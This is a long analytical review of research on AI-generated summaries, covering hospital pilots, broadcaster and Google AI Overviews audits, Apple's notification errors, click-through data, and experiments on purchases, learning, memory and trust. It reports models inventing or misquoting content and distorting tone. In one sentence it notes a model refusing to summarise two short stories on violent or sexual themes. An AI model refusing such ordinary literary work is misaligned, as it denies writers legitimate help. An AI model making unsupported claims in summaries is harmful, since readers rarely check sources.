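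Giving a model more to read did not help much either. Williams added ten research abstracts to the prompt for each trial summary, and the average support score rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,800 summaries, even a change this small is statistically significant. But the score came from the same checker that failed to detect unsupported claims, and no person compared the new summaries with the old ones.

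A person can check the summary instead, but a fluent draft can make them less careful. In a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, junior doctors received AI drafts of summaries. They changed a smaller share of the text than in summaries written by physicians, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The junior doctors may have edited less because the drafts read well rather than because they were accurate.

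A pilot at Stanford had a more encouraging result. For ten weeks in 2025, a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed draft summaries to the doctors on one hospital unit, who could use or ignore them. According to epocrates (2026), a medical reference service, Grolleau and colleagues concluded that such systems could work in active care with "minimal safety risk". TechTarget reported that they still considered the high rate of omissions the biggest obstacle. The safety results came from the doctors' own reports, so they would not include omissions that the doctors failed to notice.

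## Audits of AI summaries of news and web pages

Auditors test AI products in roughly the form the public uses. They ask a chatbot or search engine questions, save the answers and check them against the facts and the sources. Broadcasters ran the best-known audits of AI answers about news, and their own articles were among the sources.

### Two studies by broadcasters

For a study published in February 2025, the BBC opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asked them 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists rated the answers on seven criteria (Price, 2025, *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news*). Nieman Lab, a news site about journalism, reports that 51 per cent of the answers had significant issues. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, according to the German broadcaster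 DW.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the four chatbots the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters' journalists rated about 3,000 answers, and the study's main figures come from the 2,709 answers to those 30 questions.

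The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, opinions presented as fact, and opinions that the chatbot had added. A problem counted as a "significant issue" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant errors that could materially mislead a reader, while smaller errors counted as "some issues". At least one significant issue appeared in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent), followed by inaccuracies (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent).

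| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual errors | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini's poor result is mostly due to its sourcing. The audit counted the lack of a direct link to a source as a significant issue, so an answer could fail even if every fact in it was right. Gemini did best on factual errors alone, but it misquoted people more often than the others. When quotations are included, all four chatbots had serious accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers. Without Gemini, the headline figure would fall from 45 to about 34 per cent.

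The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstated the result by putting the frequency of misrepresentation at 45 per cent. That figure includes faults such as missing links, which don't misrepresent the news. A better measure is the share of answers that seriously distorted or misquoted a participating broadcaster's content, which was 15 per cent of the answers that cited one.

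The chatbots in both studies answered questions using articles they had to find themselves, so even the 15 per cent is not an error rate for summarising an article that the user supplies. Some press coverage missed this. For example, Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* says the BBC gave each chatbot 100 stories to summarise and answer questions on.

Some of the errors came from the search. Copilot, for example, told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was an article from 2006. Others came from rewriting. Gemini claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The headline figures count both kinds of error, although a chatbot given an article to summarise could make only the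 second.

### Whether the broadcasters' figures are fair

Broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots handle news badly. They compete with chatbots for readers, and the EBU used the report to demand more control over how AI companies use its members' work. The EBU was still pressing for "enforceable accountability" in July 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the 45 per cent figure in its account of the campaign. Ponsford's trade press article (2025) was blunter, with the headline *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*.

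This interest could have affected the ratings. The journalists did not know which chatbot had written an answer, but they knew that a chatbot had, and they were often judging how it had treated their own employer's work. They also had no human-written answers for comparison, and many short news items would probably fail a test of whether they give a non-expert enough context.

However, the project teams checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, which should have removed some unfair ratings. Researchers outside broadcasting also found serious sourcing problems. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news. Some made up links or cited copies of articles instead of the originals (Fortune, 2025).

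The broadcasters may also have applied different standards. The BBC found significant issues in 37 per cent of the answers it assessed, while *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives a figure of 53 per cent for DW. The difference could come from the raters, the articles available to the chatbots, or the questions, since some broadcasters added their own.

The choice of questions probably biased the test less than critics might suspect. The EBU took them from real searches and did not pick them for difficulty. It also had to choose them well in advance, so they included few breaking stories, which chatbots handle especially badly. But the results depend heavily on the mix of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With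 more questions like the second, the headline figure would have been much lower.

The broadcasters asked the questions in a less natural way, beginning each with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few members of the public would add. This may have encouraged chatbots to name a broadcaster as their source without linking to anything, a fault found in 15 per cent of answers, most of them from Gemini. But the test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because many of the broadcasters normally block chatbots from their websites and lifted those blocks for the study.

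The results are also old. The broadcasters tested free versions of the assistants, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default by the time the report came out, and both companies have released several stronger models since.

In the BBC's two rounds of testing, about six months apart, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, which suggests that the products were improving quickly. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, so a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller fall in serious accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 per cent, could be. The BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the improvement look smaller. But the second round also had fewer fast-moving stories, which should have made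 it look larger.

Chatbots did better in a newer test. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above the search results did worse. NPR had taken part in the EBU study and has the same interest as the other broadcasters, so a result that favours chatbots is more convincing. But the test covered only propaganda, and a chatbot that recognises a famous falsehood may still misquote an ordinary article.

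### Google's AI Overviews

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often did not appear for its news questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the largest check of the overviews against their sources. They ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. Overviews appeared for 65 per cent of searches phrased as questions but for under 10 per cent of the rest.

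Xu and colleagues had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10.30 p.m. (the pages gave the start time and the usual length) |
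| Not in the cited pages | 7.0% | A company called AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around the Moon without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) |

The last three rows add up to 11 per cent of claims. Xu and colleagues call the largest group "omitted", meaning that the overview added a claim that the cited pages do not contain. The study did not measure what the overviews left out.

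The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11 per cent. The software could not read posts on sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so a claim taken from a video would count as unsupported. If all the claims that might have come from such posts did, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Some of the remaining errors are false alarms caused by timing. For example, an overview might give the correct temperature, which then changes before the software saves the weather page.

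The checking model seems to have been reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which were too favourable to Google. The sample of searches is a bigger limitation. Xu and colleagues chose trending topics, and about half the searches concerned sport, so the figures may not hold for searches about a tax rule or an old novel. Health searches, where errors could do more harm, had the highest share of supported claims, at 95 per cent.

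Readers see whole overviews, and 58 per cent of these had at least one unsupported claim. The average overview had about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 89 per cent chance of being supported, only 22 per cent of overviews (0.89¹³) would have had no unsupported claims, but 42 per cent had none. The unsupported claims were therefore concentrated in fewer overviews, and in about 3 per cent of overviews, most claims were unsupported.

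A claim can also match the cited page and still be false, because the page is wrong. TechSpot described a case in which Google repeated false claims from a BBC journalist's blog post. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes a similar experience with a real company's fictional website, which made the reporter fear having missed something important in a story.

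Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* using 4,326 questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85 per cent of overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. Over the same period, the share whose cited pages didn't fully support the answer rose from roughly a third to more than half, making the newer overviews harder to verify.

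Google rejected these results. It told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old set of questions known to contain errors, and that people don't search for such things. The last objection is the strongest, since the questions came from SimpleQA, a test designed to measure how well models answer factual questions. Xu and colleagues also used one AI to grade another, but they had people check a sample of the grades. Another difficulty is that Google may write a new overview for each search, so two people who type the same words seconds apart can get a right answer and a wrong one, as The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) points out.

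A more recent audit of medical searches, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), used Oumi's checking software and shows that readers may be unable to check much of an overview. Only about half of the 24,060 statements could be scored against a cited page. For many of the others, Google had given no citation, or a cited page could not be retrieved. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

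Checking claims one at a time also misses problems with framing. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, studied overviews about a conspiracy theory concerning "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that puts shops and services within a short walk of people's homes. They found that 12.5 per cent of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Every sentence in such an overview could be accurate, because critics do make those claims. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes the same pattern in chatbots, which can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement.

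### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's summaries of phone notifications involve no search that could go wrong, because the phone gives the model the text of the alerts. When several alerts arrive from one app, the model condenses them into a line or two.

In December 2024, an Apple summary of BBC news alerts sent to iPhone users contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, then accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but the summary appeared under its name and logo, and it complained to Apple. A few weeks earlier, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had wrongly stated that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. In January 2025, another summary of BBC alerts named the winner of the world darts championship before the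 final had taken place.

Apple first promised to make it clearer that the summaries came from AI. Later in January, it suspended them for all news and entertainment apps. It brought them back with iOS 26 in September 2025, but users now had to choose whether to include news, and Apple warned them that a summary could change the meaning of a headline.

These cases show that a model can make serious errors even when it is given the text. They can't be used to estimate how often the summaries were wrong, because nobody published a count and people share only the striking mistakes. Headlines may be particularly risky to shorten because they have already lost most of their context. Removing "warrant" from a headline about an arrest warrant, for example, changes the whole story. The model also had to be small enough to run on a phone, so its errors are weak evidence of how a leading chatbot would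 summarise a full article.

News organisations now publish their own AI summaries. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 20 per cent of people surveyed in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week. A newsroom can correct such a summary before publishing it, which the BBC could not do with Apple's.

### How often people open the original

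Errors in a summary matter less if readers go on to read the source. Click records are the best evidence of whether they do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, covering about 69,000 Google searches. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

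The difference between 8 and 15 per cent does not prove that the summaries discourage people from clicking, because Google tends to show them for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not have planned to open a page anyway. A field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the summaries to randomly chosen users. The summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and did not make users more satisfied with their searches. The gap in Pew's data amounts to a 47 per cent reduction, so the summaries may well have caused most of it. Even without a summary, 85 per cent of visits in Pew's data ended without a click on a result, and many people were already relying on the headlines and snippets.

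In surveys, people report clicking on the links in AI answers far more often than Pew recorded. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 per cent of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links. If "often" means at least half the time, and these people search as much as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks on about one answer in six. Pew recorded clicks on one in a hundred. The survey covered several countries and Pew only one, but that can hardly explain the gap. People probably remember the times they clicked better than the times they didn't.

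The same caution applies to a UK survey by the polling company Ipsos for a publishers' association. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 34 per cent of people said they would click on at least one media link on a search page with an AI Overview, and 26 per cent said they would do so in a ChatGPT answer. The publishers have an interest in low figures because they lose money when readers don't click, but both figures are far above what Pew observed.

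In a Reuters Institute survey, 42 per cent of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the sources, according to Press Gazette. The widely repeated figure of 4 per cent for chatbot users is wrong, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. PPC Land, a marketing news site, compared that figure with 19 per cent for search, but the comparison doesn't show that chatbot users are less curious than people who use search engines.

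Chatbot users who click through are more likely than search users to do so to verify the news or find out more about its source. Following the link may catch an invented quotation or an outdated article, but journalists in the EBU study reported that thoroughly checking a single answer could take several hours.

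## Experiments on people who read AI summaries

Few readers open the original, so errors in a summary can affect what they decide, learn and remember. Researchers test this by comparing people who read an AI summary with people who read the full text, a human summary or nothing. The comparison with the full text shows what people lose by not reading it, and the one with a human summary shows whether the loss comes from AI or from summarising in general. The comparison with reading nothing matters too, because many people would never have opened a long report.

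### Decisions

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California San Diego, first measured how often summaries changed the tone of a text. They then used product reviews to test whether such changes affected shoppers. Their experiment tested people, whereas the investment experiment by Lee and colleagues used models as the decision-makers.

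To detect framing shifts, GPT-4o-mini labelled each source text, and then its summary, as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source text. It averaged 26.42 per cent across the models tested.

A summary can get a different sentiment label from its review without being misleading. One reviewer liked a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complained about its storage and was returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary still mentioned the customisation options, apps, poor storage and return, so a shopper reading it would have learned what the reviewer thought.

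The direction of the changes matters as well. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the study, reported each kind of change for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Adding up the changes in each direction gives these shares of all summaries:

| Model | More positive than the review | Less positive than the review | Negative review, positive summary |
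|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 2.2% |

Most of the changes these models made were towards neutral, and they rarely turned negative into positive. They did not generally make products look better.

For the purchase experiment, the researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They deliberately chose examples in which the summary had changed the review in an extreme way, such as from negative to positive. Participants said they would buy the product in 83.7 per cent of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52.3 per cent after reading the original review.

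The rise from 52.3 to 83.7 per cent is 31 percentage points, which makes a purchase 60 per cent more likely (83.7 ÷ 52.3 = 1.6). The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, both say that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy, which would mean a rise to only about 69 per cent.

Both figures apply to unusual summaries. If 2 per cent of summaries turn a negative review into a positive one, and each raises the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points, the average increase over all summaries is about 0.6 points. Smaller shifts could add to this or cancel it out, since many make a product look worse.

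The study compared the summaries with the full reviews, which is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the rewriting. But no group read summaries written by people, who might also have changed the reviews' tone. Participants said what they would buy but spent no money, and the study didn't establish which purchases they would have regretted. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small models that anyone can download, were also weak even for 2025.

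Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reports that AI hallucinated 60 per cent of the time when asked about the products. That figure comes from a separate test, in which models judged whether news items about events after the models' training were true.

Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries relied too heavily on the start of a text. They split each text into thirds and used software to score how closely the summary matched each third in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. A summary counted as over-reliant on the start if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. On average, 10.12 per cent of summaries met this definition.

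This measure is doubtful. It ignores the last third of the text, so it could miss a summary that drops the criticism at the end of a review, which is the researchers' own example of the problem. When they had Llama 3 8B summarise each third separately and gave the three parts equal space, the share of over-reliant summaries of Amazon reviews should have fallen, but it rose from 7.0 to 15.1 per cent. When they told the model to cover the whole text and preserve its tone, the share rose to 22.9 per cent, and framing shifts also became slightly more common. The purchase experiment did not test the effect of order separately.

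Shoppers often see an AI summary next to the reviews, so they should have a chance to correct the summary. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this arrangement. Participants were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them above the reviews. Some participants marked a summary as unhelpful after it had influenced them.

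General warnings about AI look less useful because these readers were already sceptical. *First Impressions* suggests prompting people to think about how a summary has affected their decision. That influence isn't necessarily harmful, since a good summary of 500 reviews may be a better guide than the three reviews a shopper has time to read.

### Learning

Melumad and Yun compared people who learned about a subject from an AI-written synthesis of many sources with people who searched the web and opened pages themselves. They ran seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In the first, 1,104 participants used either ChatGPT or Google, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than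 web search*.

After their research, participants wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned. Melumad and Yun used participants' own reports, human judges' ratings and text-analysis software to assess how deep this knowledge was. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, people who had used a language model gained shallower knowledge in every experiment, and their advice contained less information.

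infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. The evaluators found the advice based on AI syntheses less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

In some of the experiments, both groups received the same facts and the difference remained, so omissions and errors by ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation. The difference also remained when the synthesis came with web links. Melumad and Yun think it arises because people who search have to find sources, compare them and work out how they fit together, while a synthesis does that work for them. Yun, who teaches at New Mexico State University, said in a university announcement that "convenience often trades off with depth of learning".

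If this is right, a human-written synthesis, such as an encyclopedia article, should produce equally shallow knowledge. An experiment could test this by including one as a third option. If its readers learned just as little, the better advice would be to consult several sources rather than just to avoid AI summaries.

The experiments compared a synthesis with a web search, so they also provide little evidence about summaries of a single text. A student who has a model summarise an assigned chapter has already been given the source, and skips the work of following an argument and deciding which parts matter. It's reasonable to expect a similar loss of depth, but the experiments did not test this.

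Another limitation is that writing advice takes effort as well as knowledge. According to PsyPost, participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so those who had worked less to find the facts may also have worked less on writing them up. People with a personal stake in a subject, such as patients reading about their own illness, might ask the model more questions or check its answers.

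Tests of students come closer to measuring comprehension. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported a significant increase in engagement with the material but scored lower on multiple-choice and short-answer questions than a control group that used traditional study methods. They also reported more procrastination. So a student's sense of having understood a text may be a poor guide to whether a summary was enough.

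This point of comparison is closer to reading the full text than a web search is, but the study still didn't test summaries. Students also use chatbots to explain terms, answer questions and draft assignments, and any of these could have affected their scores. The same article cites another study in which people researching a topic with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine. The search engine users also seemed to explore the topic in more depth. These results fit Melumad and Yun's explanation, but this study didn't test summaries either, since neither group had a particular text to read.

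Even when researchers supply a text, keeping everything else equal is hard. *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students Learning* reports an experiment in which every participant spent eight minutes with a human-written handout and eight minutes learning from a chatbot. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions but could not make notes on the handout. Any difference in learning might come from the questions or the lack of notes rather than from who wrote the text.

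A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to read a chapter, a human summary of it, an AI summary of the same length, or nothing, and then test them on the chapter a week later. It would also need to record how long each person spent reading, because someone who learns half as much from a summary in a tenth of the time may have made a sensible choice, particularly if they use the time saved to read something else.

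### Memory

Some people use a summary to refresh their memory of something they have read or seen. If the summary contains an error, they might remember the error instead. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with a short animated video of a car accident.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how participants in the experiment watched a video of a red car approaching a junction, turning and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign (the American give-way sign). Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Of the 331 people who finished, 328 passed the attention checks.

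Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6 per cent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. Telling participants that AI or a person had written the summary made no difference to the results, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it (Neuroscience News, *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory*, 2026).

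The experiment compared two summaries and had no group that read nothing before the test. Some of the 39-point gap could therefore come from the accurate summary helping people instead of the misleading one harming them. A simple model gives a rough idea of what happened. It assumes that each participant remembered the sign, followed the summary or guessed, and that guesses were right half the time.

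- With an accurate summary, the only wrong answers come from unlucky guesses. Since 16.4 per cent of answers were wrong, about 32.8 per cent of participants must have guessed.
- With a misleading summary, the right answers come from people who remembered and from lucky guesses. Subtracting the lucky guesses leaves 28.4 per cent who remembered (44.8 − 16.4).
- The remaining 38.8 per cent followed the summary.

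The people who followed the summary may have remembered the sign correctly until the summary changed their memory, or they may never have noticed the sign, in which case trusting the summary was reasonable. A group with no summary would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the followers never noticed the sign, similar people in this group would have to guess, and the group would score about 64 per cent. If the followers all remembered the sign until they read the summary, the group would score about 84 per cent.

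SmarterArticles argues that participants remembered the video but had swapped one detail for the summary's version, since 96.6 per cent correctly recalled whether the scene was set during the day or at night. That isn't strong evidence, because almost anyone watching a video notices whether it is dark, and far fewer notice a road sign.

The researchers also planted the errors themselves by editing AI-written summaries. To find out what errors models make on their own, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the two videos. All 20 contained mistakes, 65 per cent had what the researchers classed as critical inaccuracies, and 19 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. The most striking fault was an omission, whereas the memory experiment tested a changed detail. People who remember a collision may well notice that a summary leaves it out, so a typical faulty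 summary could have quite a different effect.

These results apply to written texts only by analogy, because the source was a video and describing moving images is a different task from condensing a document. The figure of 19 out of 20 is not an omission rate for article summaries. The closest parallel for the memory result is someone who reads a report and then, two days later, reads an AI summary of it before a meeting. Someone who reads only the summary has no memory of the report to distort, and will probably believe the error.

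A misleading summary had a much weaker effect in an earlier experiment that did use a written source. In *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), 180 people read an article, then either did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. Those who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Participants who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories.

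The experiment had 180 people in five groups (about 36 in each if the groups were equal), so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The question format might also explain part of the difference from the video experiment. Participants here could answer "unsure", so those who didn't remember a detail didn't have to rely on the summary, whereas participants in the video experiment had to choose a sign.

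Timing may also matter. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident. Misleading information did more damage when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the slides. Sim, Eiger and Kohno presented the summary just before the test, so their result may be close to the largest effect a single wrong detail can have. This timing is still realistic, because people often read a summary shortly before they need the information.

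### Trust

Trust in a summary can affect whether people read further and what they think of the research behind it. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues studied this in *LLM or Human?* (2026) with 69 people who knew machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. They used 150 machine learning papers from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so that the original abstracts were almost certainly written without AI.

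Each paper had three abstracts: the authors' own, a version of it edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same model wrote from the full paper. Every participant completed three tasks. In each task, they rated the three abstracts of one paper on statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 to +2. The researchers told one randomly chosen group who had written each abstract and asked the other group to guess.

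Readers who tried to tell the abstracts apart couldn't do so reliably, though they were confident that they could. Participants rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written entirely by the model worst. Editing may have worked best because it improved only the wording and kept the authors' choice of what to include, which the model had to make itself when it wrote from the full paper.

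Participants also preferred abstracts they thought a human had written. Believing that AI wrote an abstract may have lowered their ratings, or they may have guessed that AI wrote it because it seemed poor. Experiments that change only the label avoid this problem. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in which identical texts were rated much better when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI".

A label can lower readers' opinion of a text, but it didn't protect participants' memory in the video experiment. The shoppers in *First Impressions* also distrusted summaries that still influenced them. Asking people whether they trust AI summaries is therefore a poor way to measure how much they rely on them.

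The ratings also don't show whether the abstracts deserved trust. The study compared them with the authors' abstracts and did not ask participants to read the papers. If the model had deleted a caveat, the abstract might have seemed clearer and more trustworthy. All the participants knew the field, so people outside it might react differently. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model that many readers would not choose for summarising a paper today.

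The trust score also covered trust in the research, with statements including "Based on the abstract, I trust the research" and "Based on the abstract, I expect the research to be of high quality". A paper's methods and results are the same whichever abstract a reader sees, so differences in these answers come from the abstract's wording and choice of content. Researchers may therefore gain or lose credibility because of how a model summarises their work.

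## What authors report about summaries of their own work

Authors know their own texts better than any outside rater, so they can check a summary quickly and notice errors that other people would miss. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore asked nine experienced writers to judge AI summaries of their own short stories. A writer took 5 to 10 minutes to review the three summaries of a story, while the researchers, who had to read the story first, took 60 to 90 minutes.

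Eight of the writers had a degree in writing and seven had published their work. They supplied 25 stories never put online, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories between December 2023 and January 2024. The prompt asked for about 400 words, including some analysis. Llama's context window was too small for the longer stories, so it summarised those in chunks. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

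The writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 on how well it covered the plot, how faithful it was, how well it read and whether its analysis captured the themes they intended. The table gives the share of summaries that received full marks.

| Model | Plot | Faithfulness | Readability | Analysis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 44% | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| Claude 2.1 | 39% | 30% | 59% | 43% | 43% |
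| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 8% | 32% | 20% | 18% |

Subbiah and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 and Claude could write excellent summaries, but only about half the time. They seem to have based this on the averages in the last column, which do not show how many summaries were excellent in every respect. No more than 44 per cent of GPT-4's summaries and 30 per cent of Claude's earned full marks for faithfulness, so no more than that can have earned full marks on all four qualities.

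The paper also reports that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries. This figure might be too high, because it counts every summary with less than full marks, including those that scored 3 ("mostly accurate but some details aren't clear"). It could also be too low, because some writers evidently gave full marks to summaries with mistakes in them. Seven of the writers also highlighted individual errors, and they found an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in the summaries they had given full marks for faithfulness, compared with 0.87 in those that scored 3.

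About 60 per cent of the faithfulness errors concerned what a character did or felt, which a short story often only implies. One story ended with its narrator on a mountain and the words "The cold settled into me", meaning that the narrator died, but the summary said that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. In another story, an unreliable narrator described a new girlfriend as being just like him, and GPT-4 reported as fact that the two shared a desire for a simple life. The writers also highlighted 104 interpretations that the stories did not support, the same as the number of faithfulness errors.

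Some writers were impressed by the summaries. One said that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done", and another was glad to learn from a summary that some minor characters seemed flat. Others complained that the models had reused distinctive phrases without quotation marks, which they thought bordered on plagiarism. On average, the longest run GPT-4 copied from a story was just under six words.

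Language models used as judges would have missed most of the problems. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85 per cent of the summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 27 per cent. An automatic check based on Kim and colleagues' study of novels scored all three models 0.99 out of 1, although the writers had rated Llama's summaries much less faithful than GPT-4's.

However, readers can reasonably interpret a story differently from its writer. If a model missed a theme the writer hoped to convey, human readers might have missed it too. The study had no human summaries, so it can't show whether a careful reader would have done better. The writers had also agreed to let AI companies process their unpublished work, so authors who strongly object to AI probably didn't take part. All three models are long out of date, and their error rates are now of historical interest. The design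 is still useful because the writers rated all the summaries of their stories, good and bad, whereas public complaints come only from authors who found a problem.

### The ACM's replacement abstracts

In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the world's computing research, added AI summaries to papers in its online library. They appeared in place of the authors' abstracts, which readers could see only by selecting another tab. Nelson (2026), who sits on the library's board, called this "a terrible idea" in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* and wrote that nobody had told the board beforehand.

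Many of the complaints were about accuracy. An author posting as wilbowma checked several summaries and wrote that all contained subtle inaccuracies that could easily mislead even experts. Other researchers reported mistakes in the summaries of their own papers. They also pointed out that the papers already had abstracts written by the authors and read by reviewers, and that many of the AI summaries were longer than these abstracts. According to the University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*, the long version of a summary can run to 400 words, while Nelson considers 200 a good length for an abstract.

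Authors also objected that nobody had asked their permission. A researcher with at least three-quarters of their publications in the ACM's library complained that the ACM was providing the summaries "without consent of the authors" and that readers had not opted in either. The post appears in the social media feed of Bussell, a librarian at Ohio State University.

Some authors also disliked the ACM's plan to charge for the summaries. The ACM was about to make all its papers free to read, but it planned to offer the machine-written summaries of them as part of a paid tier called Premium. Many readers would not have to pay individually, because more than 3,100 institutions receive Premium through their publishing agreements with the ACM.

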